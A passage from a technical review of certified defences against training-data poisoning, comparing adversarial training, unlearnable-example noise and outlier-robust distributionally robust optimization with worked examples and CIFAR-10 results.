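A simple model shows how such small changes can do so much damage. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature has mean y, and 40,000 weak features each have mean 0.01y, all with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the best classifier combines them with the strong feature and is right 98.7% of the time. The attacker then shifts every weak feature by 0.02 against the label, so that its mean becomes −0.01y. The table compares the classifier that is best on the poisoned data with the linear classifier that adversarial training at ε =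 0.02 would find, which uses only the strong feature.

| Training | Accuracy on poisoned data | Worst-case accuracy at ε = 0.02 | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.1% | 83.6% | 84.1% |

The worst-case accuracy is the certificate, and here it is almost exact for both classifiers. A defender who looked only at accuracy on the collected data would choose the ordinary classifier, which misclassifies 91% of clean examples.

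Tao and colleagues analyse this attack and its opposite, in which the attacker strengthens the weak features so that the learner relies on them too much. They prove that both attacks increase the clean risk, that the first does more harm, and that adversarial training reduces the damage in both cases.

#### Results on photographs

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. In the results below, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. The defender trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with the same limit. All figures are accuracy on clean test images.

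| Attack on the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Perturbations from a specially trained network (L2C) | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |
| Each image pushed towards a wrong class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Each image made easier to classify | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| One misleading pattern per class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
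| One helpful pattern per class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

Random guessing would score 10%. The random patterns are the fastest attack to generate, taking about six seconds and needing no trained model, while L2C takes more than five days. They work because the network learns to recognize the pattern and ignores the object in the photograph. Adversarial training is about as accurate on the poisoned data as on clean data, but that is 9.4 percentage points below ordinary training on clean data. A defender loses this accuracy even if nobody has tampered with the images. Training with random noise of the same size instead gives almost no protection, so the search for the worst perturbation matters.

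These results are better evidence for the defence than for the bound. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues limited the attacker to a Euclidean distance of 0.5 per image and varied the defender's radius. The best radius was about 0.4 for the shared misleading and helpful patterns, 0.25 for the attacks tailored to each image, and 0.1 for the random patterns. Theorem 1 gives no guarantee at any of these radii, because they are all below the attacker's limit. Adversarial training seems to recover accuracy mainly by making faint patterns unreliable for the learner, which takes a smaller radius than the attacker's limit.

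### From the training images to new ones

The adversarial training loss bounds the loss on the clean versions of the training images, but users care about the loss on new images. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) gives a reason to expect a larger gap between training and test loss than in ordinary training. Under certain conditions, the gap between adversarial training loss and adversarial test loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the ordinary overfitting gap on adversarially perturbed data. The second, which is never negative, is the extra loss when the opponent tailors the perturbations of new data to the trained model instead of to a model fitted to those data.

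The result requires the best model and its worst-case distribution to form a saddle point, meaning that changing only the model cannot lower the expected loss and changing only the distribution, within the allowed set, cannot raise it. Such a saddle point exists for convex losses such as the logistic loss in logistic regression, but not in general for neural networks. Other researchers have observed the same effect in neural networks and named it robust overfitting. The 2025 paper *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* addresses it with the covering-number bound described earlier, which is very loose in high dimensions.

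A defender can avoid overfitting and the need for covering numbers by holding out some of the poisoned data. If the attacker perturbs each example independently by a fixed rule, the held-out examples are a fresh sample from the poisoned distribution. Their average adversarial loss estimates the adversarial risk with a small statistical error that does not depend on network size. By Theorem 1, that risk bounds the clean risk. This statistical error is the same as in the earlier calculation for trusted examples, but the defender no longer needs any trusted examples.

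This reasoning fails if the attacker optimizes the perturbations of the whole dataset together. The clean versions of the held-out images can then affect the noise on the training images, and therefore the trained model, so they are no longer an independent test of that model.

### Unlearnable datasets

Some people perturb data to stop others from training on it. For example, someone who posts photographs online can add faint noise that makes them useless to a company training a model. Huang and colleagues introduced such "unlearnable" examples in 2021. Their method trains a model and adjusts the images at the same time, both to minimise the loss. A model learns little about the content of an image whose loss is already close to zero. Although the noise is meant to protect the data, it is still a poisoning attack from the trainer's point of view.

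Ordinary validation does not reveal the problem, because a network trained on unlearnable images does well on other images with the same kind of noise, even though it does badly on clean ones. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) found an extreme case with a related poison, where clean images act as adversarial examples for the trained network. The network fitted the perturbed training images almost perfectly, but its accuracy on their clean originals was as low as on clean images it had never seen.

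Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that someone could use the same trick to sell a useless classifier along with a validation set on which it performs well.

### A certified limit on unlearnability

Kumar and colleagues also prove that small perturbations cannot make data unlearnable for a classifier that adds enough random noise to its inputs. The ICLR 2023 version of the work, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, describes this as a guaranteed lower bound on performance. Before each prediction, the classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Write A(P) for its expected accuracy on the clean distribution P and A(D) for its accuracy on the poisoned distribution D. If labels are fixed and W₁(P, D) is at most ε in Euclidean distance, then

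$$\big|A(P)-A(D)\big|\ \le\ \operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big)$$

where erf is the error function from statistics, which rises from 0 towards 1.

If two images are a distance t apart, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each gives two distributions whose total variation distance is erf(t/(2√2σ)). For any network, the chance of a correct answer can differ between the two images by at most this amount. The transport plan that turns clean images into poisoned ones moves them an average distance of at most ε. Because erf is increasing and concave for positive distances, the average difference in the chance of a correct answer is at most erf(ε/(2√2σ)).

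The bound requires no Lipschitz constant or search for a worst-case perturbation. It holds even if the attacker moves some images further than others, as long as the average distance stays within ε. To compute it, the defender measures accuracy on held-out poisoned images, with one noisy prediction for each, and subtracts the error-function term and a small statistical allowance.

Kumar and colleagues used σ = 0.4 in their main experiment on unlearnable data. The table gives the largest possible drop in accuracy at that noise level. The last column uses an illustrative accuracy of 60% on the held-out poisoned images.

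| Average distance moved, ε | Largest possible drop | Guaranteed clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 points | 50% |
| 0.25 | 25 points | 35% |
| 0.5 | 47 points | 13% |
| 1 | 79 points | none |
| 1.74 | 97 points | none |

The last row corresponds to changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the limit in Tao and colleagues' experiments. The changes are faint, but over 3,072 values they add up to a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Reducing the possible drop to 25 points would take noise with a standard deviation of about 2.7. Colour values range only from 0 to 1, so no classifier could recognize much through that noise. The theorem therefore limits the damage from attacks with a small Euclidean distance, but gives almost no guarantee against unlearnable noise at the usual strength.

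Kumar and colleagues changed the attack to fit their theorem. They limited the Euclidean size of each perturbation and computed it with a fixed model, so that each image's perturbation was independent of the others. They suggest that a camera with built-in protection would have to use a fixed model too, since it cannot retrain its model for every photograph. They used 20,000 images to train the attacker's model, 20,000 for the victim's training set and 10,000 for validation, and tested on the 10,000 standard test images.

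The modified attack still worked on undefended networks, which had high validation accuracy and low accuracy on clean test images. With input noise, the two accuracies stayed close even for large perturbations, including when the attacker designed the poison for a noisy classifier. But overall accuracy fell substantially. At σ = 0.4, the noise is large compared with the range of each colour value.

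### Fitting the distance to the tampering

A defender who knows what kind of change the attacker can make may get a much better guarantee from a different distance measure. If the attacker can only rotate the hues of an image, applying a completely random hue rotation before classification makes the distribution of inputs the same before and after the attack, so accuracy cannot drop, however large the attacker's rotation. Kumar and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 87.9% on CIFAR-10 for hue shifts of any size. They present this result as protection against a shift after training, but the bound is symmetric, so it also applies to poisoned training data.

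Tao and colleagues give an example with adversarial training. In a two-class dataset made by other researchers, each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph. Cars always appear with a zero and trucks with a one, so a network can ignore the photographs completely. The other researchers had tried adversarial training with a limit of 0.3 on the change to any pixel, and it did not help. Tao and colleagues instead let the opponent change the digit freely and forbade any change to the photograph. They then tested the networks with the digits randomized:

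| Training of a VGG-16 network | Accuracy with digits intact | Accuracy with digits randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 49.1% |
| Adversarial, same limit everywhere | 100.0% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial, only the digit can change | 91.3% | 91.2% |

The opponent's changes here are large. The defence works because the defender knows which part of the image is unreliable, and a real attacker is unlikely to reveal this.

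### Poisons designed to survive adversarial training

Adversarial training weakens the protection people get from adding noise to their photographs, so researchers soon looked for noise that would survive it. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, choose the noise to minimize the adversarial loss instead of the ordinary one. Their method searches for a perturbation of each image that keeps the loss low even after the worst further perturbation within a chosen radius. They also average over random crops and similar transformations. Without this averaging, the noise gives almost no protection against adversarial training.

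They added noise of up to 8/255 to every CIFAR-10 training image and trained ResNet-18 networks at several radii. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. The robust noise was designed for a training radius of 4/255.

| Training radius | Clean training images | Original unlearnable noise | Robust noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 13.2% | 27.1% |
| 1/255 | 93.7% | 22.1% | 28.2% |
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 30.7% |
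| 3/255 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 35.8% |
| 4/255 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 48.2% |

The robust noise is a setback for adversarial training as a practical defence, but it does not contradict the bound. The noise limit in every row is at least twice the training radius, so the clean images may lie outside the ball. Fu and colleagues conclude that the noise limit should exceed the training radius, using the same argument that gives the defender's certificate. If the noise is no larger than the training radius, the opponent in adversarial training can undo it, so the adversarial loss is at least the loss on the clean image.

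The protection is also fragile in their own experiments. When 20% of the training images were clean, adversarial training at 4/255 reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 79.4% from training on the clean images alone. Even with noise on every image, a DenseNet-121 reached 81.5%, compared with 83.3% on clean data.

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack within the limit, with noise and training radius both at 8/255. The attack is designed to reduce the trained model's resistance to adversarial examples, not its accuracy on clean images. The poison strengthens faint features that help to predict the label, so the network learns to rely on them and an attacker can later exploit them. On CIFAR-10, the poison raised accuracy on clean test images from 82.2% to 88.1%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection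 of attacks on trained models, from 47.0% to 35.4%.

Theorem 1 bounds only the clean risk, so this attack doesn't refute it either. A defender who also wants resistance to perturbations of size ε at test time needs a larger radius. The paper uses the triangle inequality to prove that 2ε is enough, because a perturbed test image is within ε of a clean one, which is within ε of its poisoned version. In a Gaussian model like the one above, the necessary radius is only ε plus the mean of a weak feature. In the experiments, a radius of 14/255 worked best, with 48.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 80.0% on clean images.

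### How much the bound promises at realistic noise levels

The same paper's results give a rough indication of how loose the certificate is. The network trained at a radius of 8/255 has 82.2% accuracy on clean test images and 47.0% under AutoAttack. If an attacker was allowed changes of that size but made none, the actual error rate is about 18%. A defender who cannot rule out an attack has to rely on the accuracy under AutoAttack, and the certified accuracy can be no higher than that, so the bound permits an error rate of at least 53%.

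A determined attacker could make the certificate worse by choosing a poison on which every model has a high adversarial loss. The triangle inequality limits this. Every point within ε of a poisoned image is within 2ε of the clean original. If θ̂ minimizes the adversarial loss on the poisoned images (x′ᵢ, yᵢ) exactly, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\hat\theta;x_i,y_i)\ \le\ \min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x-x_i\|\le2\epsilon}\ell(\theta;x,y_i)$$

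No poison within the limit can push the clean training loss above the lowest adversarial loss a model could reach on clean data at twice the radius. For noise of 8/255, that means resisting changes of 16/255, which is harder than the task on which the network above scored 47.0%. The bound also assumes exact minimization, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

Actual attacks have done much less damage than this allows. The 2022 paper also tested four earlier poisons at equal limits of 8/255, and clean accuracy after adversarial training ranged from 77.4% to 83.7%, compared with 82.2% without poison. But these attacks were designed for ordinary training, so their failure is weak evidence about how much damage the worst poison within the limit could do.

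## Arbitrary outliers and the methods built to withstand them

Adversarial training is suited to defending against an attacker who changes every example slightly. Another kind of attacker replaces a fraction β of the examples with arbitrary ones, which is called total variation contamination. On unbounded data, distant outliers inflate the radius of the Wasserstein ball, which in turn inflates the certificate. They can also lead robust training to choose a bad model.

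### Who moves first

Blanchet and colleagues assign poisoning to robust statistics instead of DRO because of who moves first. In DRO, the environment changes after the trainer has chosen a model and can no longer react, so it makes sense to prepare for the worst. A poisoner moves first, so the trainer can try to undo the damage, which Blanchet and colleagues express as

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal R(\hat D_n)}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]$$

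The rectification set, R(D̂ₙ), contains the distributions the data might have had before contamination. This min-min method uses the most favourable of them, while the min-max method of DRO uses the least favourable. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and 500. A robust statistician would give the 500 little weight. The opponent in DRO may instead move more mass towards 500 if that raises the loss.

The objection concerns the choice of model, not the truth of the certificate. The bound can be true and the model still poor.

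### One distant point in a regression

Suppose 50 clean points lie at (1, 1) and 50 at (−1, −1), and the model predicts y as θx with absolute error as the loss. The slope θ = 1 fits perfectly, and a model that always predicts zero has a loss of 1. An attacker replaces one of the points at (1, 1) with (1000, −1000), so β is 1%. The average loss on the poisoned data is

$$0.99\,|\theta-1|+10\,|\theta+1|$$

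The outlier pulls the slope towards −1 about ten times as hard as the other 99 points pull it towards 1. Ordinary training therefore gives θ = −1, which has a clean loss of 2.

The outlier is 1,414 from the point it replaced, so the W₁ distance between the clean and poisoned data is 14.14. For absolute error, when both inputs and labels can move, a ball of that radius adds a penalty of 14.14 × √(θ² + 1).

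| Slope θ | Loss on poisoned data | Worst-case loss | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.98 | 21.98 | 2 |
| −0.83 | 3.54 | 21.89 | 1.83 |
| 0 | 10.99 | 25.13 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Every worst-case loss in the table is a valid bound. But robust training selects the slope −0.83, which has the lowest bound and a higher clean loss than always predicting zero. The perfect model has the highest bound of the four because it fits the outlier worst.

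Nietert and colleagues prove a general limit on this damage. If the ball contains the clean distribution, the excess risk of plain Wasserstein DRO with p = 1 is at most 2ρL, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss. The trained model's clean risk is at most its worst-case loss over the ball. Training minimizes worst-case loss, so the trained model's worst-case loss is at most the best model's. Every distribution in the ball is within 2ρ of the clean one, so the best model's worst-case loss is at most 2ρL above its clean risk. In the example, the limit is 40 and the actual excess risk is 1.83. The limit grows in proportion to the radius ρ, which increases as the outlier moves further away.

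If the trainer instead keeps the radius small, the model is worse and has no certificate. Suppose the radius is 0.1 and the attacker puts the outlier at (1000, −1,000,000), on a line with slope −1,000. Robust training then fits that slope, which gives a loss of 1,001 on clean data. Nietert and colleagues use outliers of this form in their regression experiments because they can raise the excess risk of plain Wasserstein DRO without limit.

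### Rectifying the outliers

A min-min method can avoid this, but not with the same W₁ ball. With a budget of 14.14, the trainer can move the outlier onto the line y = x, which gives slope 1 zero loss. But moving the other 99 points onto the line y = −x takes a budget of only 1.4, so slope −1 reaches zero loss first as the budget grows.

Outlier rectification works better with a transport cost that grows more slowly than distance, so that one long move has a lower total cost than many short ones. If the cost is the square root of the distance, the total is 0.38 for moving the outlier onto y = x and 1.18 for moving the other points onto y = −x. With a budget of 0.38, the slope 1 fits the rectified data perfectly, while the slope −1 still has a loss of about 1.3.

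Optimism gives up the certificate because, if the rectification set contains the clean distribution, the most favourable loss in the set is a lower bound on the clean loss, not an upper bound. An earlier best-case method is also hard to use on large problems because it requires non-convex optimization, as Nietert and colleagues note.

Trimming, which discards the examples with the highest loss, is also optimistic and can fail in high dimensions. Li and colleagues show this for DORO, a 2021 method whose algorithm repeatedly drops the examples with the highest current loss and updates the model on the rest. In their counterexample, the task is to estimate the mean of a standard normal distribution. With 10,000 dimensions, nearly every clean point is about 100 from the origin. The attacker places 1% of the data at a single point, also 100 from the origin, which shifts the average by 1. The squared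 distance from this average is 9,801 for the poisoned points but about 10,000 for a typical clean point. Trimming the furthest 1% therefore removes clean points and keeps all the poison.

### A distance that discards part of the data

Nietert and colleagues keep the min-max form but change the distance. Their outlier-robust Wasserstein distance lets the defender replace a fraction β of one distribution before measuring how far the rest has to move:

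$$W_p^{\beta}(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\mu':\ \mathrm{TV}(\mu',\mu)\le\beta} W_p(\mu',\nu)$$

where TV is the total variation distance. In the regression example, this distance between the clean and poisoned data is zero at β = 1%, however far away the outlier is. The radius ρ now has to cover only small movements of the remaining data, so the method handles an attacker who shifts every example slightly and also replaces some of them completely.

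The new distance is not enough by itself. The opponent can also use the fraction β, and on unbounded data it could place that mass so far away that the worst-case loss would be infinite. The ambiguity set therefore contains only distributions from a class 𝒢 of plausible clean distributions:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{\nu\in\mathcal G:\ W_p^{\beta}(\hat D_n,\nu)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]$$

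In the main case, 𝒢 contains the distributions whose variance is at most 1 in every direction. This assumption applies only to the clean data, so the poison can be anything, whereas Farokhi's lemma also restricts the poison's tails.

#### The excess-risk bound

For this class and p = 1, Nietert and colleagues prove that the excess risk is at most a constant times

$$L\,\big(\rho+\sqrt{d\beta}\big)$$

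for any β up to 0.49, where d is the dimension of the data. Only the best model's loss has to be Lipschitz, so L does not depend on the other models.

The proof is similar to the one for plain Wasserstein DRO, but we have to ignore a fraction 2β of the mass for the other distributions in the ambiguity set to be within about 2ρ of the clean one.

The limit on variance bounds the W₁ distance that fraction can account for. The mean squared distance of the data from their mean is at most d, so a fraction β of the mass can lie at an average distance of at most √(d/β). Removing it moves the distribution a W₁ distance of at most order β × √(d/β) = √(dβ). The W₁ distance between any two distributions in the set is therefore at most of order ρ + √(dβ), and the best model's loss can differ between them by at most L times that.

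The containment argument also applies here, so the optimal value of this problem is a certificate if the clean distribution belongs to 𝒢.

#### Why the dimension appears

No method can improve on this order for Lipschitz losses in general. To prove this, Nietert and colleagues consider data in which a fraction 1 − β of the clean points lie at zero and the rest are widely spread. One half of each example's coordinates predicts the other half, either with the same sign or with the opposite sign. The attacker replaces all the spread-out points with zeros. The trainer then sees the same dataset in both cases and must guess the sign. A wrong guess raises the loss by about L√(dβ).

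The bound improves under stronger assumptions. If the clean data have tails as light as a normal distribution's, the term √(dβ) falls to β√(d + log(1/β)). With d = 10 and β = 1%, that is a drop from 0.32 to 0.04, ignoring constant factors. If the best model's loss depends on the data only through k linear combinations of the coordinates, k replaces d in the bound. In linear regression k is at most 2, because the loss depends only on the model's prediction and the label.

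The radius still has to include the sampling error of order n^(−1/d). Nietert and colleagues show that a smaller radius can work for some smooth losses with p = 2, but the part of their bound due to outliers does not shrink as β falls to zero.

#### What the defender has to know

The defender needs an upper limit on the size of the small shifts, because no procedure can infer it from the poisoned data. The defender also needs to know, at least roughly, either β or the spread of the clean data. Without either, the defender cannot tell from the data whether a distant cluster is an attack or a genuine part of a widely spread distribution. Overestimating these quantities is safe but gives looser guarantees.

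### Clipping and an ordinary ball

Careful clipping gives the same order of error with an ordinary W₁ ball. The derivation below comes from neither paper. Suppose the clean sample's mean squared distance from a centre z₀ is at most σ². The trainer pulls every training example further than R from z₀ back to distance R.

This clipping never increases the Euclidean distance between two points, so the small shifts still contribute at most ρ. A replaced example and the original are now at most 2R apart, so the replacements contribute at most 2Rβ. Clipping also displaces the clean data. An example at distance t moves by t − R if t is above R, which is never more than t²/(4R), so the average displacement is at most σ²/(4R). The total is smallest at R = σ/√(8β), where

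$$W_1\ \le\ \rho+2R\beta+\frac{\sigma^2}{4R}\ =\ \rho+\sigma\sqrt{2\beta}$$

When σ is about √d, plain Wasserstein DRO on the clipped data has an excess risk of order L(ρ + √(dβ)), plus sampling error. In the regression example, the clean points have a mean squared distance of 2 from the origin. If the trainer assumes a limit of 3, clipping brings the outlier to about 6.1 from the origin and the radius is 0.245. Robust training then gives the correct slope of 1, with a certificate of 0.43 instead of 21.9.

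The centre must not itself be sensitive to outliers. Nietert and colleagues use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest third of the values in each coordinate and averages the rest. They also tried filtering out suspicious points and then applying plain Wasserstein DRO, but found that this can multiply the effect of the small shifts by √d. The one clear advantage of their own method over clipping is its better bound when only k combinations of the coordinates matter.

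### The dual problem and the tail average

To make the problem computable, Nietert and colleagues replace the variance limit with a limit of σ² on the mean squared distance from a robustly estimated centre z₀. They also let the defender discard mass only from the observed data, and increase the radius to compensate. The worst-case loss then equals

$$\inf_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge0}\Big\{\lambda_1\sigma^2+\lambda_2\rho^p+\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\beta}\Big[\sup_{\xi}\ \ell(\theta;\xi)-\lambda_1\|\xi-z_0\|^2-\lambda_2\|\xi-Z\|^p\Big]\Big\}$$

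The expression in square brackets is a version of the robust surrogate. It penalises moving an example away from its observed position Z, as Sinha and colleagues' method does, and also penalises placing it far from the centre.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which banks use to measure the risk of large losses, is here the average of the largest 1 − β fraction of the values. For the ten losses 1, 2, …, 10 and β = 10%, it drops the 1 and averages the rest, which gives 6. Trimming does the opposite and would drop the 10.

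This pessimism is appropriate for a certificate. If an attacker inserts examples and removes none, the clean examples make up a share 1 − β of the training set, but the defender does not know which examples they are. Their average loss is at most the average of the highest 1 − β share of losses, which is the best possible bound without further information and requires no transport calculation. If losses are never negative, this bound is at most the average training loss divided by 1 − β. With 1% poison and an average training loss of 0.050, the average loss on the clean training examples is therefore at most 0.0505. As a training objective, however, CVaR ignores the examples the model fits best and concentrates on those it fits badly, which may be the poison.

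### Does the method favour outliers?

This is Li and colleagues' main criticism of outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO. They prove that as ρ goes to zero, the worst-case loss becomes a combination of CVaR and the highest possible loss, and the computable version becomes CVaR alone. They conclude that the resulting model is not robust to outliers in the training data, and that the method is better suited to outliers in the test data. The review by Blanchet and colleagues supports this concern with a related family of DRO methods, which reweight examples instead of moving them. In these methods, the worst-case distribution gives more weight to examples with above-average loss.

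But Li and colleagues define the problem without the class 𝒢, and their result for the computable version lets the limit σ² go to infinity. They treat the moment limits as aids to computation. Nietert and colleagues include 𝒢 in the original definition, and their excess-risk theorem depends on it. With a fixed limit on the spread, the theorem still holds at ρ = 0, with a bound of order L√(dβ) that does not depend on where the outliers are.

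The regression example shows how much the limit matters. All the methods in the table assume β = 1%. The two in the middle use ρ = 0, and the last two set a limit of 3 on the mean squared distance from the origin.

| Method | Chosen slope | Worst-case loss | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Wasserstein ball, radius 14.14 | −0.83 | 21.9 | 1.83 |
| CVaR, no limit on spread | −1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
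| Outlier-robust set with limit on spread | 1 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Clipping, then a ball of radius 0.245 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |

CVaR chooses almost exactly the outlier's slope, as Li and colleagues predict. The limit on spread prevents the opponent from keeping the outlier, because 1% of the mass at that distance would raise the mean squared distance to about 20,000. The opponent can move 1% of the mass no farther than about 10 from the origin, which adds 0.14 to the correct model's loss.

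The objection therefore does not apply to the method as Nietert and colleagues define it, but it is a fair warning about using the method without knowing the spread. If the trainer sets the limit to 100 instead of 3, training still gives a slope of 1, but the certificate rises to 1.4. If the limit is above about 20,000, the poisoned dataset itself satisfies it, so the limit no longer rules out the outlier.

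Li and colleagues' example of estimating a mean with squared error is also somewhat persuasive. Without 𝒢, the worst-case loss is infinite for every p below 2, so it gives no basis for choosing between estimates. Limiting the mean squared distance makes the loss finite, but Nietert and colleagues' theorem for p = 1 does not cover squared error, and their theorem for p = 2 has a term of order d that remains even when β is tiny. Li and colleagues point out that existing robust estimators can estimate the mean with error of order σ√β + ρ, where σ² here limits the variance in any direction.

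### Small experiments with regression and classification

Nietert and colleagues tested their method on linear regression with absolute error. They used between 10 and 100 examples, each with ten dimensions including the label. They shifted every label by 0.1, then multiplied the inputs of a random 10% of the examples by 8 and their original labels by −64. They ran the outlier-robust method with an assumed poisoned fraction of zero, 10% or 20%. The excess risk was low when the assumed fraction was at least the true fraction, as the theorem predicts. Halving or doubling the assumed radius made little difference in this experiment.

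The method also beat plain Wasserstein DRO in linear classification with the hinge loss, but by a smaller margin, because those outliers could not drive the excess risk of plain DRO to infinity. A third experiment made the same comparison on regression with three outputs.

These experiments ran on a laptop and tested the theory on very small problems. The researchers measured excess risk on the clean training sample, so the results don't show how the method performs on new data. The outliers followed a fixed formula that exploits plain Wasserstein DRO, and no attack was tailored to the new method. Clipping before plain DRO would have been a stronger baseline.

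### Separating contamination from later shift

Li and colleagues separately model poisoning before training, as a fraction β of arbitrary examples, and a shift after training, as a W₁ ball around the clean distribution. Their problem reduces to ordinary robust learning when there is no later shift, and to ordinary Wasserstein DRO when there is no poison.

Because of this separation, the ball also does not have to cover the attack, so an infinite cost for changing a label does no harm. A flipped label counts towards β, and the theorem makes no assumption about the labels.

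For convex Lipschitz losses of a linear score, the ball becomes a norm penalty on the weights. The remaining task is to minimize the average clean loss plus this penalty, using contaminated examples. To do this, Li and colleagues rewrite the loss for label y as

$$\ell_y(t)=\max_{|a|\le\zeta}\big\{a\,t-\ell_y^*(a)\big\}$$

where t is the model's score, ζ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and ℓ\* is its convex conjugate, a function that records where the tangent line of slope a crosses the vertical axis. This represents a convex loss as the highest of its tangent lines. Each example now has its own slope aᵢ, and the examples affect the update of the weights θ only through the average of the vectors aᵢxᵢ. Estimating an average from contaminated vectors is a standard problem in robust statistics.

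#### How the algorithm estimates the average

The estimator detects poisoned points using the variance along different directions instead of distances. In the example that defeated trimming, the clean data have variance 1 in every direction, but the poison raises the variance along its own axis to about 100. The estimator finds the direction of greatest variance and scores each point by its squared deviation along that direction. The poisoned points score about 9,800, while the clean points rarely score more than 25. The estimator then lowers the weights of the highest-scoring points and repeats the process.

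The full algorithm alternates between the weights and the slopes. In each round it

1. extrapolates the slopes from the previous two rounds,
2. computes a robust estimate of the average of aᵢxᵢ,
3. updates θ using that estimate and the norm penalty, and
4. updates each slope aᵢ from its own example, even if the example is poisoned.

The last step is safe because a poisoned example changes only its own slope. The next robust average treats that example as an outlier, and because the slopes are limited, they can't make the clean vectors look much more spread out. So the same clean examples remain reliable in every round, even though the algorithm's earlier choices depended on poisoned examples.

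Li and colleagues prove that the final model's DRO objective is within order

$$\sigma\,\zeta\,\sqrt{\beta}\;\|\theta^*\|_2$$

of the best achievable value with high probability, where σ² limits the variance of the clean inputs in any direction and θ\* is the best model. The number of examples has to be of order d log d/β, also multiplied by the square of a limit on the length of the weights if the guarantee is to cover new data.

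The error has no factor of √d. This is consistent with Nietert and colleagues' lower bound, because a linear model depends on only one or two combinations of the coordinates, and for such models their own bound is also of order √β. Li and colleagues' main improvement is in the dependence on sample size, since their bound avoids the n^(−1/d) sampling term.

However, this bounds excess risk rather than certifying clean risk. The defender cannot compute even the excess-risk bound, because the theorem gives no value for the constant in front of the error and the length of θ\* is unknown.

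### Unbalanced transport

Unbalanced optimal transport also keeps distant outliers from dominating the distance. It lets the transport plan create or destroy mass for a fixed penalty per unit, so the most an outlier can add to the distance depends on its mass and the penalty, not on how far away it is. Unlike Nietert and colleagues' distance, this approach does not need a fixed fraction to discard, but the trainer has to set the penalty.

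Li and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues that builds an ambiguity set this way and subtracts a penalty based on prior knowledge from the loss to reduce the influence of suspicious points. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with contaminated data, the method did better than both plain and outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO. But it has no explicit bound on estimation error, so the results support it as a training method but not as a certified defence.

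### Which results need convexity

| Result | Condition on the loss | Needs convexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nietert and colleagues' excess-risk bound, p = 1 | the best model's loss is Lipschitz in the data | no |
| Their dual formula | limited growth in the data | no |
| Their finite convex program | highest of finitely many concave functions of the data, and convex in θ for training | yes |
| Li and colleagues' algorithm and error bound | convex, Lipschitz function of a linear score | yes |

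Absolute error and the hinge loss meet the condition for the finite program because each is the maximum of two linear functions. The logistic loss does not meet it, but Li and colleagues' algorithm can handle that loss.

The excess-risk bound formally covers neural networks, but it assumes that training minimizes the worst-case loss. If training falls short of that minimum, the bound grows by about the size of the shortfall, which nobody can measure for a deep network. The certificate does not depend on the shortfall, because any λ₁ and λ₂ in the dual formula give a valid bound, provided the trainer can bound the inner maximum from above.

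## A neural network trained with a poisoning bound

Nietert and colleagues tested their outlier-robust method on small linear models. Bennouna and colleagues trained deep image classifiers with holistic robust training, a method they presented at ICML 2023. It uses a DRO loss designed to cover poisoning, small perturbations and sampling error together. The method made fewer errors than ordinary training when a tenth of the training labels were wrong. But the training procedure computes only an approximation of the bound in their theorem, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing for photographs at realistic sample sizes.

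### The ambiguity set

The method replaces the Wasserstein ball with a combination of two other balls. One uses a version of the Lévy-Prokhorov distance, which is the smallest fraction of the mass that a transport plan has to move further than a tolerance ε:

$$\mathrm{LP}_\epsilon(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\pi}\ \Pr_{\pi}\big(\|Z-Z'\|>\epsilon\big)$$

At ε = 0 this is total variation. In the example with the clean dataset 0, 3 and 6, the poisoned dataset 0, 3 and 9 has distance 1/3 for any tolerance below 3, and the dataset 1, 4 and 7 has distance zero for a tolerance of 1. A ball of radius β contains every distribution an opponent can make by moving a fraction β of the mass anywhere and the rest by at most ε. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) proves that it contains no others. Kuhn and colleagues show that the distance is symmetric, so a ball around the poisoned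 sample contains the clean one if the attack was within these limits.

In the earlier example with small colour images, a Wasserstein ball needed a W₁ radius of 0.65 to cover replacing 1% of the data, which also let the opponent move every image by 0.65. A Lévy-Prokhorov ball with β = 1% and ε = 0 covers the same attack and leaves the other 99% unchanged. It also covers flipped labels without a penalty κ. But the opponent can put a fraction β of the mass on the worst example in the whole input space, so the loss must have an upper limit.

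The other ball accounts for sampling error. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions on finitely many points is

$$\mathrm{KL}(G',G)=\sum_z G'(z)\,\log\frac{G'(z)}{G(z)}$$

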